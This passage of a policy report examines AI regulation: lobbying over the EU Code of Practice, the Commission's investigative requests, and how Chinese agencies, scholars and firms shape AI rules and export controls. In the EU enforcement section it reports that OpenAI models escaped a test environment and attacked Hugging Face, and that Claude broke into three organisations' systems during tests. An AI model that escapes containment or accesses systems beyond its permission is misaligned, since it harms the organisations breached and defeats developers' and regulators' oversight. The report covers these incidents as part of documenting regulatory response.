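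The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring", saying that everyone used the same channels and had the same chance to contribute (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the first provider workshop, in which it explained that developers could talk directly with the chairs because the Code was mainly addressed to them.

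This earlier explanation is a better defence. The Act lets developers take part in drawing up a code, while others may "support" the process, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also points out. Developers know their models best, and a code that none of them signed would have been useless. But the law does not require the drafters to withhold the minutes from everyone else. Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious allegation in June 2025, when the text was nearly finished. Their opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, said that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version.

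The best evidence that access changed the text concerns discrimination, and it is stronger than anything known about RAND and section 4. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Fortune (2025) reported that members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the chairs were presenting mandatory tests as "entirely voluntary". The chairs may still have had their own reasons for the change, such as doubt that anyone could measure discrimination in a model without knowing how customers would use it.

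The campaigners also filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman about three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). All three had ties to large technology companies; Wavestone, for example, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which would have given them some influence over what the chairs read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict of interest.

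Companies' main complaint was that the chairs were adding to the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told member states that it went beyond the Act. The lawyer Yann Padova told IAPP that drafters can unintentionally create new requirements when they try to make a vague duty clearer.

The chairs replied in the drafts that the Act's provisions had been their main guide, and the third draft stressed that the AI Office had chosen them for their independence, including their lack of financial interests (European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The companies had a point about outside evaluation, since the Code requires it and the Act only mentions it as an option. But they were free not to sign. Meta didn't sign, while about two dozen others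 did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### From requests to investigations

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it could only ask companies to cooperate. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether it had formally requested access.

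Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

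The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and it first used them later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers that give incorrect or misleading answers risk a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

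On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the Office's panel of scientific experts, which includes Bengio, to discuss the escapes. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Legally, this was still a request for information, though some news outlets called it an investigation.

On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

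The commissioner also said that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, but only the voluntary Code says this clearly. The difference matters a great deal for Meta, which did not sign the Code, though it may matter little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which did. Her remark is what companies had feared in 2025, when they argued that officials would come to treat the Code as law.

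The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Companies that break the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

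The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Officials seem to have two answers, and no court has ruled on either. One official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That would explain why the Commission wanted to know about European victims. Bloomberg's sources described the escapes as a possible failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory would apply even without a European victim, and it has some support in the Act, which requires developers to reduce risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it.

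### Where the bargaining went

In some ways, formal procedure did make the EU more coherent. Companies can read the threshold, their duties and the maximum fine, whereas American officials kept their testing framework secret. One office applies the rules, and no other part of the EU has publicly tried to take over that job. Representatives of the governments that nearly blocked the rules in 2023 joined the AI Office in declaring the Code adequate only three weeks after it came out.

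Each agreement left the hardest question for a later and less visible negotiation. Governments and Parliament could not agree in 2023 on how strictly to test models, so they left it to a code. The code's chairs settled much of that, but the Commission still has to decide how to treat tests that go wrong before a release. The participants also changed each time. France, Germany and Italy had asked for a code, but member states had little influence on its content, partly because the board that represents them started work only after drafting had begun. Developers had to lobby governments from outside the trilogue, but they had their own meetings with the Code's drafters.

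Legislators are also still working on the AI Act. In late 2025, the Commission proposed changes to it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with technology companies' lobbying positions and concluded, in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, that the companies had shaped it. A trilogue on the changes broke down in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

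The Commission also has conflicting aims. It enforces the AI Act, but it also negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. His administration had already written to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft Code. The AI Office answers to a commissioner who has to consider these trade concerns, which an independent regulator could leave to others. If the proceedings slip from December to January or later, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether legal work or trade negotiations caused the delay.

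## China: regulators, scholars and the making of AI rules

American politicians often talk about China as a single competitor with a single plan. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the United States could not let its rival "write the rules of the road" for AI. This kind of talk relies on the unitary actor model, which seems to suit China better than most countries because one party controls the state and Xi Jinping has spent more than a decade consolidating his power.

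Political scientists have long used a different model, called fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed it in the 1980s from research on China's energy sector. Leaders in Beijing set the direction and can settle any dispute, but they don't have time to settle most of them. Ministries and provinces often hold the same rank, so they cannot give each other orders, and a policy that affects several of them needs their agreement. Officials therefore bargain for support and send upwards only what they cannot settle. Andrew Mertha later argued that journalists and activists could exploit the divisions between agencies to influence policy. But the Party sets the limits on all this, and voters and courts have little say.

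### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described a similar pattern in AI policy. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, took finished rules apart and tried to trace each term and requirement back to its origin. He pictures the process as a funnel with four layers:

1. Events in the real world create a problem, as ChatGPT did in late 2022. Economic and political conditions limit what officials can afford to do about it.
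2. Party ideology and Xi's priorities determine how officials understand the problem. In 2018, for example, Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others.
3. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, companies and journalists argue about remedies. They rarely propose anything that contradicts Xi's known wishes.
4. Party and state agencies turn some of the proposals into rules and bargain over the wording.

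In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found that outside experts and the agencies had done most of the policy work on AI. He thought they had unusual freedom because the subject was new and technical, and ministries had not yet spent decades defending positions on it.

Sheehan highlights two research bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, and its engineers and policy analysts have worked closely with regulators. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies how other countries regulate algorithms. Its founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI. Sheehan also names two individual scholars, Zhang Linghan, a law professor, and Sun Ping, who studies delivery workers.

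### From a face swap to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019, an internet user calling himself Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip spread quickly, and after a backlash he removed it within two days. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) treats this as the start of public debate in China about deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. Two months later, a subcommittee of the legislature proposed banning the use of technology to fake a person's likeness, and said that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

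The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, had plenty of power but few staff who understood AI. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a technical committee. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with the big internet companies and asked firms for details of software that could make or detect deepfakes.

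In August, a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days, and people worried about what it might do with their faces. In November, the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued rules requiring labels on faked audio and video. The rules were vague about which products they covered, and Sheehan thinks they were probably a hasty response to Zao.

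Up to this point, officials had talked about "deepfakes". In May 2020, the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a report in which it called the word unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" for all AI-generated media. Tencent also makes games and films, so it had a lot to lose if regulators treated the whole technology as a kind of fraud. The Party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" that December, when it listed them among many subjects that needed rules. But the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration published in January 2022 were about "deep synthesis". The final version, which the agency signed with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022, required companies to watermark generated content and add a visible label if it might mislead people.

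Tencent's influence on the wording is more plausible than RAND's influence on the computing threshold in Biden's order, because Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. He could not find out how the term got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have asked for it, or officials may have adopted it because it was already in use. The term was a mixed success for Tencent because it covered text and image editing as well as fake faces, and so did the rules.

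The drafting procedure gives outsiders several chances to make suggestions. One bureau of the Cyberspace Administration writes a draft and sends it to the agency's other bureaus and to other ministries. The agency then publishes a draft for comment, revises it and consults the ministries again. Officials may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation and sometimes ask them to draft parts of it.

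The Cyberspace Administration wanted its rules on recommendation algorithms to control which news stories apps promoted, but the rules also came to include protections for workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, drawing on research by Sun Ping and other sociologists, described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. After a public outcry, the draft rules of August 2021 required companies to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason. But the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for similar protection seven weeks before the draft, so the drafters may also have been following instructions. The authorities did not become more tolerant of riders who organised themselves, and arrested a prominent organiser in 2021.

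The final version of those rules also banned the use of algorithms for unfair competition. The clause appeared when the competition regulator became a co-signatory, and Sheehan thinks it was probably added in exchange for that agency's support.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after officials signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules technically covered chatbots, but the Cyberspace Administration decided it needed new ones. It published a draft under its name alone on 11 April 2023, then issued a much looser version with six other agencies on 10 July. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) and *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (The China Project, 2023) compare the two texts.

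| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers to "the public", which the draft did not define | Providers to the public in China; organisations that only research AI or use it internally are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| False output | Providers must prevent it | Providers must be more transparent and reduce harmful falsehoods |
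| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must stop and remove it, report it, and fix the model by retraining or other means |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases | None specified |
| Support for industry | Little | New articles on shared computing power, public training data and Chinese chips |

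A few changes made the rules stricter. The July version covers foreign services that people in China can access, and it lets inspectors demand the training data itself, whereas the draft asked only for a description of it.

Sun and Zeng think several of the changes came from comments by legal experts and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Research institutes connected to the industry ministry also commented, so the ministry could press for changes through its experts as well as through official channels. Sun and Zeng do not say which comment led to which change.

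The new signatories included the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Their signing is telling because neither had signed the rules on algorithms or deep synthesis, and the new articles on computing power and data fell within their fields, much as the competition clause had appeared when the competition regulator signed. The China Project also took the placement of their names above those of the industry and public security ministries as a sign of the government's emphasis on innovation, but the order is poor evidence because it matches the State Council's usual list of ministries.

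The Cyberspace Administration approved a final version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period ended, which suggests that it did not resist for long. Sheehan also points out that China's leaders had become more worried about the economy and about falling behind in AI. They may have wanted looser rules even without pressure from the companies.

In practice, regulation then became stricter. Companies already had to enter their algorithms in a government registry, which was not formally a licensing system. According to Sheehan, regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, and companies negotiated with them informally. Eleven companies had received approval by early September. In October, a standards body published a draft of the tests that a model would have to pass, including a requirement that at least 90 per cent of its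 answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. This licensing system is not apparent from the April and July texts alone.

### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration led work on the early AI rules because they dealt with online content. It has a weaker claim to lead on rules for factories, laboratories and exports. Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes how agencies divide the work.

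| Body | Main job | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content and data security | Drafts rules for public AI services and runs the registry |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy | Technical standards; supervises CAICT |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and innovation | Research funding and ethics principles |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Data centres, investment and, increasingly, coordination |
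| Ministry of Public Security | Policing | Cybercrime and network security |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade | Export controls |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | International talks on AI |

These bodies also answer to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position in the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, while Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. A third vice premier, He Lifeng, handles trade talks with the United States and has allies in the planning commission. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' responsibilities and has not put any one of them in charge of AI. This account is partly inferred from job titles, which show who could intervene in a decision but not who did.

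### The law that keeps being postponed

A general AI law could settle some of these overlaps. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing one, and Sheehan expected a draft by the end of 2024. Scholars began writing their own drafts. That summer the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, produced a model law that proposed a national AI office and a list of risky products that would need permits. Experts analysed it in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). A group that included Zhang Linghan published another draft in March 2024, and Zhejiang University has also produced one.

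The government has been slower. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Two months later, the State Council said in its annual plan that it would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, National Law Review reported. But the bills on the legislature's own agenda dealt with subjects such as childcare and road traffic, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

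On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission again promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. China still had no national AI law, as the business magazine Caixin noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). According to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, Wang also described safety standards for every stage of a model's life, trial schemes in which companies could make mistakes under supervision, and a duty to disclose safety incidents. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration would have been the obvious agency to announce these measures, and the planning commission seems to have gained influence since then.

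Despite the delay, Beijing has not necessarily given up on a comprehensive law. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that rules on protecting children online were added to and dropped from official plans several times before they passed. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the current five-year plan, the plan favours "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials let a technology develop and step in when a particular risk appears. A single comprehensive law does not fit that approach well.

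The Cyberspace Administration has continued to write rules for one type of product at a time. In December 2025 it proposed rules that would require AI companions to remind users to take a break after two hours, according to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026).

### Safety bodies and frontier models

None of these rules focused on the dangers that worry the British and American testing institutes, such as help with biological weapons. China's technical bodies have taken more interest in these dangers. In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee and a computer emergency centre published a second version of their *AI Safety Governance Framework*, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, and sets out a way to grade risks. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory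 had published its own framework for frontier risks with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association both appeared in February 2025. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing institute. The association is a network that includes CAICT, Tsinghua's institute and the Shanghai laboratory. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. It is not a government agency, although foreigners sometimes treat it as China's equivalent of AISI.

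The clearest rule for frontier models came from trade officials. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that met any of three conditions:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
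- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

The computing threshold is the same as in Biden's order and California's SB 53, and the commerce ministry said it had looked at international practice. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about a fifth as much computing power, because Chinese companies are short of chips. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, so the parameter condition would matter much more at first. The top-ten condition could cover almost any successful model, since the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

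A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The draft fits that view better, since it would do nothing about a dangerous model that stayed in China. It also exempts technology already public, and the ministry promised simpler procedures for open-source models, even though anyone could misuse them.

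The licences were only a proposal, but a requirement to register exports began on the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of such a temporary system and thinks officials wanted better data before they decided what to license. As in Washington that June, officials had no law for frontier models and used existing export controls instead.

Control over exports is divided between agencies. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, the commerce ministry reviewed the deal first. The planning commission then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it.

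### The expertise-authority gap

The United States and China have both said they want to talk about AI safety. Asia Society argues that mistrust is only one obstacle to such talks. It says each country also has an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to make decisions.

On the American side, CAISI can test models but cannot stop a release, while the Treasury, which leads the talks, has no testers. Asia Society also points to the Energy Department's nuclear security administration, which most accounts leave out. Since April 2024, it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It has more relevant experience than most of the offices competing to run AI policy, but no authority over the models' release.

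China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but it specialises in regulating content. The Shanghai laboratory and other technical bodies know more about frontier risks, but have no power to act on what they find. They also seem to lack CAISI's close working relationship with AI companies and links to security agencies. The foreign ministry can discuss principles abroad but cannot give orders to the industry ministry or the army, and it relies on Tsinghua's institute for much of its expertise.

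Asia Society's main evidence that including technical bodies matters is the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led it without those bodies, and it did not continue after the change of president in Washington. This is only one case, and a new administration might have dropped the talks whoever took part. The analysis also recommends a larger role for technical experts like those its authors work with, which gives them a possible interest in the conclusion, though it may still be right.

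The next attempt has begun in much the same way. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The commerce ministry presented the dialogue as a result of the trade talks, with He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge, and said the two had already held the first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The foreign ministry described it as a path to global governance led by the United Nations (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The date of the first meeting was also unclear, because the American side was calling the November talks the first.

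Bessent and He have the authority that the Geneva delegations lacked, but neither is an expert on AI. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They will need to bring testers to do this. A week after Bessent's remarks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next session was due on 27 November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

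So far, Chinese and American leaders have found it easiest to agree on principles. In 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Leaders can make such agreements without anyone testing a model, but checking whether an army keeps them is much harder.

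### Could Xi overrule all of this?

Xi can override any of these agencies, and sometimes has. He cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder criticised regulators. He sent back ministries' plans for private tutoring companies, and he personally associated himself with the pandemic lockdowns. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the scholars and ministries influence policy only until Xi takes an interest in an issue.

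Sheehan accepts that Xi has this power but doubts that he used it on the early AI rules. State media usually credit Xi when he directs a policy, but did not do so here. The rules also lack the uncompromising style of his other interventions. Officials also loosened the generative AI rules in three months, and they would have been reluctant to water down a text that Xi had approved.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Xi may intervene without publicity, and officials who can guess his wishes do not need instructions. Rivalry between agencies does not prove that he is weak either, since he may have divided their responsibilities on purpose, which would keep them bringing their disputes to him. But a command from the top may have started lower down. Sheehan thinks the Central Committee called for rules on deepfakes in 2020 partly because the Cyberspace Administration had spent years promoting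 the subject. It is also unclear whether the AI law stalled because the leaders lost interest or because the ministries failed to agree.

Researchers cannot settle such questions from outside. Sheehan had to infer which bureau drafted each regulation from the office that received public comments. The advisers he interviewed had an interest in believing that advice matters. He started from finished rules, so he could not see proposals that officials had quietly dropped. He could trace only the public debate that censors had allowed. His detailed cases come from one agency's rules for online services, so they reveal little about how the army or the security ministries make decisions on AI, which hardly anyone outside China knows.

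His findings may also soon be out of date. Sheehan observed that scholars and companies can argue fairly freely about technical subjects but hardly at all about sensitive ones such as Taiwan. Xi now discusses AI with Trump in person, and in Shenzhen he called for both countries to keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If frontier models become a matter for heads of state, Chinese experts will probably argue about them less openly, and foreign researchers will have less public evidence to study.
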